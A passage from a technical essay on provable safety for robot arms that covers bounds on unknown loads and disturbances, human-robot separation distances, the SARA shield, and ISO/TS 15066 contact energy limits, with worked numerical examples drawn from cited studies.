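The most direct way to get a bound is to list the unknown physical quantities and give each a range. This works well for loads because the arm's equation of motion has a convenient property. For one joint that holds a mass m at distance r, with the angle q measured from the horizontal, the torque is

τ = (r²q̈ + g r cos q)·m

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The bracket contains only things that the sensors measure or the engineer knows, and the unknown mass just multiplies it. A whole arm without friction works the same way, and engineers write its equation as τ = Y(q, q̇, q̈)θ. The matrix Y is known, and θ is a list of unknown constants such as masses and moments of inertia. The angles appear inside sines and cosines, but the unknowns never do. For a given motion, the required torque therefore lies between the values at the ends of the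 range. An engineer who has checked a 1-kilogram pot and a 2.5-kilogram pot of the same shape has also checked every weight in between.

Adaptive control starts from such a range and corrects an estimate θ̂ while the arm moves. The difficulty for a proof is that the estimate is wrong at first, and the arm has to be safe during that time too. An adaptive barrier function handles this by charging the error against the safety margin. With a single unknown, the proof tracks

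h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2Γ)

where the adaptation gain Γ sets how quickly the estimate changes. The controller updates θ̂ in such a way that this quantity stays non-negative if it was non-negative at the start. Since the subtracted term can't be negative, h stays non-negative too. The proof doesn't need the estimate ever to reach the true value.

It does need a starting margin of h ≥ (θ − θ̂)²/(2Γ). If the load estimate may be off by 2 kilograms and Γ is 40 (in kilograms squared per metre), the arm has to start with a margin of at least 5 centimetres. An error of 4 kilograms requires 20 centimetres, because the required margin grows with the square of the error.

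A larger gain reduces the required margin, but control engineers avoid large gains because they amplify sensor noise, can set off oscillations and can push the motors to their limits. Even a simple system can require a large gain. The first simulation in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems* (Mirtaba and Cohen, 2026) models a mass on a line whose dynamics have two unknown coefficients, both equal to 10 but initially estimated as 0. When the mass starts three quarters of the way to its limit, the starting condition requires a gain of at least 228.

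Their remedy is to compute a fast estimate with the large gain, smooth it with a low-pass filter, and give only the smoothed version to the controller. The smoothed estimate lags, so the barrier condition needs an extra margin, which grows as the smoothing gets stronger. In the simulation, both the old and new methods kept the mass within its limits, but the new one used smoother commands and less effort.

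For an arm, solving the equation of motion for the acceleration also means inverting the mass matrix, after which the unknowns no longer appear as simple multipliers. Mirtaba and Cohen therefore leave the equation as it is. They use the barrier condition to choose a safe joint velocity and an adaptive torque controller to make the arm follow it. Their theorem covers the errors of both layers together. In a simulation, a two-joint arm stayed within a 30-degree limit although the reference motion swung each joint by 45 degrees. The assumed bound on the parameter error was loose, at about two and a half times the size of the true parameters.

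The simulated arm followed exactly the equation the proof assumes, with no gravity or friction, and only the constants were unknown. A real gearbox is harder to describe with θ, because friction that depends on temperature or on how long a joint has rested isn't a constant times a known expression. The definitions also set no limit on torque. Kim's objection to unproved barrier functions applies here too, since someone still has to show that real motors can produce the torque the controller commands.

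### Disturbance observers

An engineer can also estimate the remainder without identifying its causes. A disturbance observer runs a copy of the model alongside the arm. At each time step, often a thousandth of a second, it predicts the joint positions from the last command and compares them with the measured ones. If a joint keeps lagging behind the prediction, the observer adjusts ŵ, its estimate of the remainder, until prediction and measurement agree. This estimate combines the effects of different causes, such as a heavy pot, a stiff gearbox and a person leaning on the elbow.

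The method needs only position measurements and a rough model. Its error bound depends on how quickly the remainder changes, because the estimate of a changing remainder always lags slightly. Let L be the fastest rate at which the remainder can change and ω the observer's bandwidth, which measures how quickly it reacts. For a common design, the error after start-up is at most 3L/ω. If the remainder changes by at most 10 metres per second squared per second and ω is 80 per second, the bound E is about 0.38 metres per second squared, slightly more than the coffee pot's effect at full braking. A higher bandwidth tightens the bound until sensor noise becomes the main source of error.

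Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots*, tested this on a real PUMA 500, using three of its joints. They treated the arm's own torque controller as a closed box, as most buyers have to. Their model was extremely crude, with the acceleration of each joint equal to a constant times the command, so gravity, friction and load all counted as remainder. The arm carried 1, 1.5 or 2 kilograms and had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. The smallest distances to the wall were:

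| Barrier filter | Smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Crude model only | 5.9 mm |
| With the observer's estimate | −0.4 mm (crossed the wall) |
| With the estimate and its error bound | 26.1 mm |
| With a rival observer's estimate | −0.6 mm (crossed the wall) |
| With the rival's estimate and its error bound | 56.8 mm |

In the first row, the filter with only the crude model presumably kept the arm clear of the wall because the model's errors happened to push the arm away from it. In a second test, a constant voltage on the waist motor pushed the arm towards the wall, and this filter let the arm cross it. The filter also failed in a third test, in which gravity pulled the arm towards a virtual floor. The full method kept the arm on the correct side in both of these tests.

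The theorem behind the method requires a known limit on how fast the remainder can change, for all states and all commands. Zhang and colleagues set this limit to the fastest change in the observer's estimates during recorded runs. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it isn't a proven limit. The observer's estimate is a smoothed copy of the remainder, so, noise aside, its fastest change can be slower than the remainder's. The next run might also contain a faster change than any recorded.

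The limit also depends on the filter. Because the coffee pot takes away a sixth of each braking command, a filter that switches instantly from no braking to full braking makes the remainder jump from zero to 0.33 metres per second squared, which no finite L can bound. An engineer can make the assumption hold again by limiting how abruptly commands may change, but the arm then takes longer to reach full braking and so needs a larger safety distance.

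### Gaussian processes and the smoothness constant

A disturbance observer keeps no record of past disturbances, so if a joint always sticks at 40 degrees, the observer has to estimate the effect again on every pass. A learned model can store the effect, and Gaussian process regression is a popular choice because it gives an uncertainty with each prediction.

The inputs are a set of states at which someone has measured the remainder, and a kernel, which is a formula for how similar the remainder should be at two states. The method combines nearby measurements into a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small close to the data and grows with distance from it. Under certain conditions, the real remainder satisfies

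|w(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

for a suitable multiplier β. An engineer can then use μ(x) as the estimate ŵ and βσ(x) as the error bound E in the robust barrier condition, so the margin is thin where the arm has plenty of data and thick where it has little.

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, do this with a model that updates while the machine runs. The cost of Gaussian processes grows steeply with the number of measurements, so they keep this number fixed. Each new measurement replaces an old one that largely duplicates the others, and they reserve part of the memory for states far from the current one. Their examples are a pendulum and a mobile robot, not an arm. For p measurements with bounded noise, they use the multiplier

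β = √(b² − YᵀΩ⁻¹Y + p)

where YᵀΩ⁻¹Y is a number computed from the measured values Y, the kernel and the noise. The remaining quantity, b, is an upper limit on the remainder's norm in the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. Roughly speaking, the norm is large if the function is large or changes abruptly. Gutierrez and Hoagg assume that b is known, which they describe as standard.

An example with one measurement shows how much the error bound depends on such assumptions. Suppose the arm measures the remainder at a joint angle of 40 degrees and finds zero, with noise of 0.1 metres per second squared. The engineer assumes that b is 2 and that the remainder stays similar over about 10 degrees. With a standard kernel, the error bound is 0.22 at 40 degrees, 1.78 at 50 degrees and 2.24 at 70 degrees. The last value exceeds the braking limit, so the filter can't guarantee any braking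 there. If the engineer assumes similarity over 40 degrees instead, the bound at 70 degrees falls to 1.48 without any new measurements.

Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on unknown terrain, with a gap in the middle of the measurements. With suitable kernel settings, the predicted uncertainty correctly widens across the gap, but wrong settings can shift the prediction and make it overconfident.

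The constant b causes the most trouble because measurements can show that a proposed value is too small, but never that it is large enough. The friction could have a narrow bump between any two measured angles, which would make b large.

Implementations have often been less rigorous than the theory. Much of the evidence comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, in which a machine tries controller settings one after another and uses the same kind of bound to avoid dangerous ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that implementations typically replace the proven multiplier, β, with a rule of thumb, which voids all the safety guarantees. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), adds that apparently every earlier implementation of this family of algorithms did so, usually by setting β to 2.

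The 2 comes from the normal distribution, where about 95 percent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. That figure applies to a single prediction at one state and assumes the kernel is right, but a safety proof needs the bound to hold at every state the arm visits. In the formula above, β can reach 10 with 100 measurements and a b of 2. Other proven bounds are tighter. The follow-up cites numerical experiments in which a valid bound was only slightly wider than those given by the usual rules of thumb, so this part of the problem seems fixable.

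The unknown b is harder to deal with. Experiments with too small a value led to significant safety violations, and the follow-up concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice as long as they rely on a bound on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes the algorithm overly cautious, and proposes estimating the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further and proves safety for an algorithm that estimates the norm. Any such proof needs another assumption about which functions are plausible, because the measurements alone do not determine b.

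The algorithm in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses a limit on the function's slope, known as a Lipschitz constant, instead of b. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* argues that this constant is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as b. For an arm, a slope limit at least has a physical meaning, namely how much the friction can change per degree or per unit of speed. But friction changes direction almost instantly when a joint reverses, so a valid slope limit there is very large.

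### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no kernel and no limit on smoothness. It needs past errors from cases that resemble the ones to come.

Suppose an engineer has the arm make nine moves with a variety of kitchen objects and records, for each move, the largest difference between the predicted and the actual deceleration. Sorted by size, the nine errors are 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.41 metres per second squared. To cover 80 percent of new moves, the engineer multiplies the number of errors plus one by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth smallest error, 0.28. (If the result isn't a whole number, it has to be rounded up.)

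The proof assumes that the tenth move comes from the same conditions as the other nine. The tenth move's error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and it is no larger than 0.28 in eight of them.

If the error stays within the bound of 0.28, the arm brakes at 1.72 metres per second squared or more and needs at most 29 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. For 90 percent coverage the bound is 0.41, and the stopping distance grows to 31 centimetres. For 95 percent the bound would be the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist. The engineer needs at least 19 calibration moves for 95 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent. A failure rate of one in a million would require 999,999.

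Each recorded error has to be the largest of a whole move. If the engineer recorded errors at single instants, the 80 percent would apply to single instants, and a move consists of thousands of them. The 80 percent is also an average over all the sets of nine moves that the engineer might have recorded. An unlucky set, with only light objects, gives a bound that covers far fewer moves.

An engineer can easily and unknowingly break the requirement that new moves resemble the old ones by recording the errors with the safety filter off and then switching it on. The filter makes the arm brake harder and more often than it did during calibration, and the unknown load matters most during hard braking.

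In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) used a related statistical method on a real UR5e arm. Their safety proof needs the arm's built-in controller to remove velocity errors at a certain rate. They estimated this rate from 99 recorded motions of two wrist joints, allowed for a small violation ε, and checked the result on 499 new motions. They concluded, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 7.39 percent of motions break the condition.

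Their formula adds the observed failure rate to an allowance for the size of the sample. The allowance is 6.8 percentage points, so the observed rate must have been about 0.6 percent, or 3 motions out of 499. The arm's true failure rate may well be much lower than the bound, but proving it takes a lot of data. Shrinking the allowance to 0.1 percentage points would require about 2.3 million test motions. With the current data, it remains possible that one motion in 14 breaks the condition the safety proof depends on, although such a motion won't necessarily end in a collision.

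Shen and colleagues then had the two joints avoid forbidden regions. When the barrier gain was below the estimated rate, the joints stayed out of these regions at every setting. At the highest of these gains, raising ε from 0.027 to 0.08 roughly tripled the smallest clearance. When they chose gains without regard to the estimated rate and made no allowance for ε, the joints slightly entered the regions.

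### How wide a bound the arm can afford

An engineer can always make a bound true by making it wide enough, and for loads this reduces performance less than one might expect. If the arm in the wall example may carry anything up to 7 kilograms, the moved mass is at most 17 kilograms, and the stopping distance from 1 metre per second grows from 25 to 43 centimetres. The arm could still stop within 25 centimetres if it slowed to 0.77 metres per second. Losing a quarter of the speed near obstacles seems acceptable if it means never having to guess the weight of the load.

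Bounding the unknown part reduces performance more when that part is large compared with what the motors can do. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters in simulation, on a seven-joint Kuka iiwa7 and a four-joint excavator arm. In the iiwa7 simulation, a slowly varying disturbance of up to 200 newton-metres acted on each of the first three joints. The difference between the empty and the full coffee pot is about 10 newton-metres. The first filter ignored the disturbance, the second assumed the largest possible disturbance at every moment, and the third used an observer's estimate plus a margin. The tracking error is the typical distance from the desired joint angles, in radians.

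| Filter | iiwa7: time outside limits | iiwa7: tracking error | Excavator: time outside limits | Excavator: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 25.9% | 0.175 | 27.5% | 0.228 |
| Worst case | 0% | 0.247 | 0% | 0.374 |
| Observer | 0% | 0.115 | 0% | 0.140 |

The worst-case filter kept the arms within their limits but followed the task worst. The researchers also had to scale down the disturbance on the iiwa7's last four joints, because the worst-case inequalities would otherwise have had no solution. The observer did better on both counts because the real disturbance was usually far below its maximum, and its filter had to allow only for the error in the disturbance estimate.

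This advantage depends on the disturbance changing slowly. In another test on the excavator, the researchers varied how quickly the disturbance changed. When the disturbance repeated every 24 seconds, the tracking error was 0.160. When it repeated every 8 seconds, the error rose to 0.380, about the same as the worst-case filter's error in the main comparison, though the disturbance had a different shape there. The arm still broke no limits, but the researchers computed the margin from the true disturbance, which is possible only in simulation.

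Their proof also assumes that the arm breaks no limit while the observer is still settling, which is part of what a safety proof should show. An engineer could close this gap by using the worst-case filter until the estimate has settled, if the motors are strong enough.

### Picking up an object outside the data

Suppose an engineer collected all the data with the gripper empty or holding objects of up to 1 kilogram, and someone asks the arm to move a full coffee pot weighing 2.5 kilograms.

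If the bound comes from a range of loads, it still holds as long as the range includes 2.5 kilograms. The proof for an adaptive controller assumes that the unknown mass is constant, but the mass changes when the arm lifts the pot. The proof therefore has to start again with the new error, and the arm needs the required starting margin at that moment. It may not have that margin if it lifts the pot right next to an obstacle.

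A disturbance observer needs no data about pots, and its estimate moves towards the new value by itself. With a bandwidth of 80 per second, the estimate takes about 0.08 seconds to account for 95 percent of a sudden change. During that time the usual error bound doesn't hold, and a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 8 centimetres. The proof for the iiwa7 assumes that the observer has already settled, but it has to settle again with each new object.

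A Gaussian process can fail with less warning. If its inputs are only joint angles and speeds, the arm is still moving through states that the data cover, so σ(x) stays small even though the predictions are now wrong. The method's main attraction is that σ(x) grows far from the data, but it does so only along the inputs that the engineer has chosen. If the load is one of them, σ(x) grows when the arm lifts something heavy, and the filter slows the arm down. The conformal bound stays at 0.28 whatever the arm is holding.

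Combining methods avoids most of this. The arm can lift each new object slowly under a bound that covers the arm's full rated load, weigh the object from the joint torques, and then speed up under a narrower bound. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a wide bound adds little to it at low speed. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm in the wall example stops within 2 centimetres even with 7 kilograms in its gripper. Once it has weighed the pot to within 100 grams, it can move at 1 metre per second with a stopping distance of just under 32 centimetres, instead of the 43 centimetres it would need for an unknown load.

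The weighing needs its own error bound, and the arm must repeat it whenever the load changes, for example after pouring some coffee. The weighing also measures only properties that affect the joint torques. A slow lift shows how heavy the pot is, but not how hard the arm can brake before the pot slips from the fingers.

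## Stopping or slowing the arm before it injures a person

An arm can weigh a coffee pot before it speeds up, but it can't find out in advance where the person at the table will reach. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, accepts two strategies for handling this uncertainty, though it does not cover household products. Speed and separation monitoring slows the arm early enough that it always keeps a protective distance from people. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits the force of impact. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) summarises both strategies and turns the standard's rules into a barrier function.

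Factories usually keep people and robots apart with a light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody crosses it. That doesn't work in a kitchen, where the person is inside the arm's workspace and may want the arm to hand over a plate. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), which presents a set of simulated tasks for people and robots, found that stopping before contact was too restrictive for handovers. It added a mode that slows the arm before any contact to 5 millimetres per second, or 10 centimetres in 20 seconds.

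### The distance needed to stop in time

Suppose the arm moves at speed v towards a person who approaches at speed v_h. The control system needs a reaction time T, the arm then brakes at the rate a, and the cameras locate the person to within a distance Z. The arm has to start reacting while the person is still at least this far away:

S = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + Z

The term v_h(T + v/a) is how far the person can move toward the arm before it stops. The terms vT and v²/(2a) are the distances the arm travels during the reaction time and during braking.

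Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no part of a person approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure they take from a machinery standard. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a measurement error of 5 centimetres and the 10-kilogram arm from the wall example, the distances are:

| Situation | Person's travel | Arm's travel | Total with error |
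|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at 1 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.36 m |
| Same, with a 2-kilogram pot in the gripper | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 1.57 m |
| Same, with 7 kilograms in the gripper | 1.52 m | 0.53 m | 2.10 m |
| Arm at 0.25 m/s, empty | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0.45 m |
| Arm at 1 m/s, braking at 10 m/s² | 0.32 m | 0.15 m | 0.52 m |

In the first row, the person's possible movement accounts for 0.96 of the 1.36 metres. If the engineer knew the person would sit still, 40 centimetres would be enough. The unknown pot adds only 21 centimetres, 16 of them because the person has longer to approach while the arm brakes.

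The formula leaves out much of what makes kitchen tasks hard to model. The grip on a greasy plate and the sloshing of the coffee affect whether the task succeeds, but a proof that the arm won't hit a person requires only the arm's position and how quickly it can stop.

### A stop prepared in advance

A fixed separation distance is often larger than necessary, because the arm may be moving away from the person or able to stop sooner. Thumm and colleagues' safety filter, the SARA shield, instead checks each planned motion against every movement the person could make during that motion. It extends an earlier shield from *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022). On the real arm, the check runs about 167 times per second, and each cycle has five steps.

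1. The shield converts the latest output of the policy into an intended motion and takes only the next time step of it, about 6 milliseconds.
2. It adds a fail-safe trajectory, a braking motion that follows the same path until the arm stands still.
3. It calculates two reachable sets. Each part of the person's body gets a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), which grows over time by the distance that this part could travel, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay. Each link of the arm gets a capsule that follows the planned motion, plus an allowance for tracking error.
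4. It divides the whole motion, including the braking, into short intervals and checks each interval for overlaps between the arm's capsules and the person's.
5. If every interval passes, the arm carries out the one intended step. If any interval fails, the arm follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

The 2022 shield rejects any overlap, so the arm always stops before contact. The SARA shield accepts an overlap if the arm would be moving gently enough when it occurs.

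Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the cameras locate the person's hand to within 2 centimetres. By the time the arm stops, the capsule around the hand has grown by 50 centimetres in every direction. It overlaps with a large part of the table, but only when the arm has almost stopped. Thumm and colleagues say that such checks let an arm keep working with a person about 20 centimetres away.

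The proof that the arm stays safe indefinitely is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. If it begins a cycle with a fail-safe trajectory that has passed the check, it also begins the next cycle with a verified way to stop. If the new motion passes the check, the arm takes one step and has a newer fail-safe trajectory. If the new motion doesn't pass, the arm still has the old trajectory, which ends in a stop. The old trajectory remains valid even though the person has moved since the check, because the person's reachable set already contained every movement that the assumptions allow.

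The shield also meets Kim's requirement to prove that a suitable command exists, because it computes the braking commands before the arm needs them. It is a kind of predictive safety filter whose only backup motion is braking, so it is somewhat conservative and will stop the arm in places where it could have dodged.

The policy can run much more slowly than the shield. In an example from Thumm and Althoff, the policy chooses a new goal 5 times per second while the shield checks 250 times per second. They plan ordinary motions with low acceleration limits, but on the fail-safe trajectory they let the arm brake as hard as the manufacturer allows.

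### From pain to a speed limit

An engineer who permits contact has to decide how hard the arm may hit someone. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from DGUV, the German accident insurers whose institute helped develop the limits, the permitted strain is either the point where pressure becomes pain or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk assessment.

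Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe how such limits are converted into speed limits. Researchers in Mainz pressed slowly on 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now part of ISO 10218, allows at least twice these pressures for impacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

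The specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The arm acts as a mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, and the tissue as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum and energy then gives the energy in the spring, which must not exceed the energy at the force limit F:

½ · (m_R m_H)/(m_R + m_H) · v² ≤ F²/(2k)

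For a hand, the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. An energy limit of 0.49 joules corresponds to a force of about 270 newtons, which compresses the tissue by 3.6 millimetres. If the arm acts like a 4-kilogram mass, this limit allows it to hit a freely moving hand at up to 1.37 metres per second. If the hand is trapped against the table, it can't recoil, so m_H is effectively infinite and the speed limit drops to 0.49 metres per second.

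Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't make this change for a trapped hand. It applies different force limits to brief and sustained contact but doesn't change the masses.

### Clamped and free contact

The difference between free contact and clamping is larger with sharp objects. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which free contact caused serious skin injuries only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them when the body part was trapped. A shield that can't distinguish the two cases has to treat every contact as clamping.

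The SARA shield assumes clamping unless it can rule it out, for example because the hand's reachable set doesn't touch the table or because the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the hand. For the width of each body part, the shield uses a measurement that 95 percent of people don't exceed, and it relies on someone to report a user with an unusually large body.

The shield can also rule out clamping if every point of the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because a turning link can lift at one end while the other end comes down on a person's fingers. The shield runs similar checks for body parts that could be caught between two links of the arm. If two hands might lie on top of each other, it adds their widths and applies the lower of their limits.

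It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for the body part, the shape of the arm at that point and the type of contact. These are some of the limits, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt surface, clamped or free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

For an arm that acts like a 4-kilogram mass, 0.02 joules means a speed of 0.1 metres per second, while 0.375 joules allows 0.43.

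Oddly, the full list allows a wedge-shaped tool to hit a free hand with 2 joules, about four times as much as a blunt one. This is because the list mixes two definitions of harm. The blunt limits come from the standard, which draws on pain thresholds, while the limits for free contact with sharp shapes come from experiments on skin damage that used animals' dew claws in place of human skin. An engineer who wanted to prevent pain as well as cuts would have to cap the sharp limits at the blunt ones.

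### Experiments with the SARA shield

To measure how much the shield slows an arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people working beside a stationary robot arm. Each person spent three minutes on each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling parts. The researchers then simulated the arm moving objects back and forth among the recorded people, using different safety methods, and measured how much of its path it completed compared with an arm with no safety method. The results below are for a blunt gripper. The last column shows whether each method is provably safe under the paper's assumptions.

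| Method | Path completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the mass the arm presents at the contact point | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
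| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

With sharp grippers, the full shield still reached 92.5 percent because most possible contacts were free. The people were recorded without a moving arm to react to, but a test on the real arm gave similar results. With an edged gripper, the real arm completed 93.7 percent of its path with the SARA shield, compared with 55.9 percent when it had to stop before contact.

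It isn't clear why distinguishing clamping from free contact gained ten percentage points with a blunt gripper, since the listed limits for blunt surfaces are the same in both cases.

The researchers also had the arm hit a certified force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so the impacts tested the arm and the energy calculation but not the tracking of a person.

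To test free contact, Thumm and colleagues had the arm hit a pendulum whose mass they varied from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. In 145 collisions, the pendulum never swung up with more energy than the shield's limit, so the collisions passed on no more energy than the limit, which is arguably what matters to the person. The arm itself may have had more energy than it passed on. Thumm and colleagues argue that it can't have, but conservation of energy only implies that the pendulum can't receive more energy than the arm had.

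*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checked a factory robot against these limits and found a peak energy of 0.295 joules, which is 60 percent of the limit for a hand but nearly three times the limit for a face. In the factory, the arm stays below 1.2 metres to make contact with heads unlikely, but the face of someone sitting at a kitchen table is at roughly that height.

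### The assumptions in a kitchen

The SARA shield's guarantee depends on five main assumptions. All of them are reasonable in a laboratory, and each could fail in a home.

| Assumption | In the laboratory | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The person's position is known within a fixed error and delay | A motion-tracking system follows the person | A camera loses a hand behind the cereal box |
| No body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | People do calm assembly tasks | Someone lunges for a falling glass |
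| The arm follows its planned motion within a fixed error | The arm has a known gripper | The arm holds a full pot and brakes more slowly than planned |
| A fixed model contains everything that could trap a person | The researchers know where the table is | Chairs move and drawers open |
| The person doesn't move into a harmful contact | The measuring device stands still | Someone turns round and walks into the arm |

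The position assumption is probably the most fragile. If the cameras don't detect a child under the table, the shield has no capsule to check for that child, however large the margin for measurement error.

If a hand moves faster than the shield assumes, the shield's protection weakens gradually. A hand at 3 metres per second covers 90 centimetres during a 0.3-second stop, while the shield allows for 48. The 2022 shield assumed 2 metres per second and cited the same machinery standard. Assuming a higher speed is easy, but it makes the arm stop or slow down more often.

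If a chair is missing from the model, the shield can misclassify a clamping contact as a free one. For an edged tool and a hand, it would then allow 0.375 joules instead of 0.02, almost 19 times as much. Treating every contact as clamping avoids this. In the simulation, this reduced the share of the path the arm completed to 82.3 percent, which seems acceptable in a room where the furniture moves.

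The last assumption, that the person adds no speed, applies only when the shield calculates how hard a contact would be. When it calculates where contact is possible, it assumes that the person can approach at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the arm moves at 0.1 metres per second and a hand comes towards it at 1.6, they collide at 17 times the speed the shield allowed for, and with the same masses the energy is 289 times as high. Thumm and colleagues note that most force-limiting methods also assume that the person adds no speed. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do if someone runs into it while it stands still. A blunt arm is no more dangerous in that case than a piece of furniture.

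The energy limits also cover only the first impact. If the arm keeps pushing after it has trapped a hand, a separate system has to detect this and release the hand. In the experiments, a force sensor on the gripper did this within a tenth of a second. The pain data come from healthy adults, but a household may include a toddler or someone with fragile skin.

### Heavy and sharp objects

The weight of the load affects both the stopping distance and the force of an impact. Suppose the shield models the arm as a 4-kilogram mass and lets it move at 0.49 metres per second near a hand, which puts the calculated energy at the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact. If the gripper holds a 2.5-kilogram coffee pot that the model leaves out, the actual energy is about 0.8 joules. With the correct mass, the shield would have slowed the arm to 0.39 metres per second. Weighing each new object therefore helps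 here too.

An arm can't measure an object's sharpness from its joint torques. In the SARA shield, an engineer sets the most dangerous shape for each link in advance, which works if the gripper always holds the same tool. But a kitchen arm might pick up a spoon and then a bread knife. If the shield still treats the gripper as blunt, it allows nearly 25 times as much energy as it should for a sharp edge against a trapped hand.

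The simplest remedy is to always assume an edge. The experiments suggest this would hardly slow the arm down. But the edge in the list is a test shape, and its limits may not hold for a freshly sharpened kitchen knife. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the committee behind ISO/TS 15066, used a knife as an example of when a robot needs proper guarding even if it is weak. The energy limits also don't cover scalds, so an arm could comply with all of them and still scald someone by gently bumping them with an open pot of coffee.

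### Objections to the standard

To find the mass m_R for the collision formula, the standard takes half the mass of the arm's moving parts and adds the payload. Thumm and colleagues call this calculation incorrect, citing earlier measurements, and say that engineers should use the reflected mass, which is the mass the arm presents at the contact point in the direction of the impact:

m_u = 1/(uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

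Here u is the direction of the impact, J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point, and M is the mass matrix. Lynch and Park's two-link arm has 1 kilogram at the elbow and 1 kilogram at the hand, so the halving rule gives a reflected mass of 1 kilogram. When the elbow is at a right angle, this is correct for an impact across the forearm, which moves only the mass at the hand. An impact along the forearm moves both masses, so the reflected mass is 2 kilograms, twice what the rule gives.

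Zanella and colleagues report that on real arms the rule tends to overestimate the mass, which makes robots needlessly slow, but that it is unsafe in some postures. A 2022 study of how engineers interpret ISO/TS 15066 measured impacts by commercial robots. For two of the robots, in one position, the calculated force was more than 100 newtons too low, even though for one of them the researchers had used the robot's full mass and expected an overestimate.

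Thumm and colleagues also object to the standard's reduced-speed mode, which they say treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, an arm that acts like a 16-kilogram mass exceeds the limit for a hand, and one that acts like a 3.6-kilogram mass exceeds the limit for a face. Their own arm acted like a 4.3-kilogram mass in the pendulum test. Even a light robot can injure someone at that speed if it has a sharp tool.

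They based this criticism on the 2024 final draft of the new standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions, suggests a partial answer. The 2025 edition requires engineers to measure contact forces and pressures and to assess contact with the head and face specifically, so the safety argument does not have to rest entirely on either the halving rule or the speed limit. Measurement works well for a factory robot with a fixed task, because an engineer can find the worst contact points and test them. A general-purpose arm has no fixed list of such points, so its safety argument depends more on the calculation.

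The people who develop the standards don't seem to have replied directly. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) presents the revision mainly as spelling out requirements that careful readers could already infer, and doesn't discuss the mass formula. Nelson Shea works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. DGUV says that newer studies have measured how people respond to real impacts, so the older estimates can now be checked, and that the next revision will take the results into account. Those results concern how much force a body can tolerate, so they won't settle the arm's effective mass at impact.

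## Guarantees while the robot touches and carries objects

An arm has to touch objects to carry them, so a safety guarantee has to set limits on contact rather than forbid it. For example, it can cap how hard the hand presses or set a minimum grip.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a contact-rich task as one that needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. Wiping up crumbs is contact-rich by this definition, but carrying a plate isn't, because the contact between fingers and plate should stay the same after the grasp. However, proving that it stays the same takes much of the mathematics used for contact-rich tasks.

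### Sticking, sliding and separation

A fingertip near a plate can be apart from it, stick to it or slide along it. Two quantities describe the difference between touching and not touching, the gap φ between the surfaces and the force γ that presses them together:

φ ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0, φγ = 0

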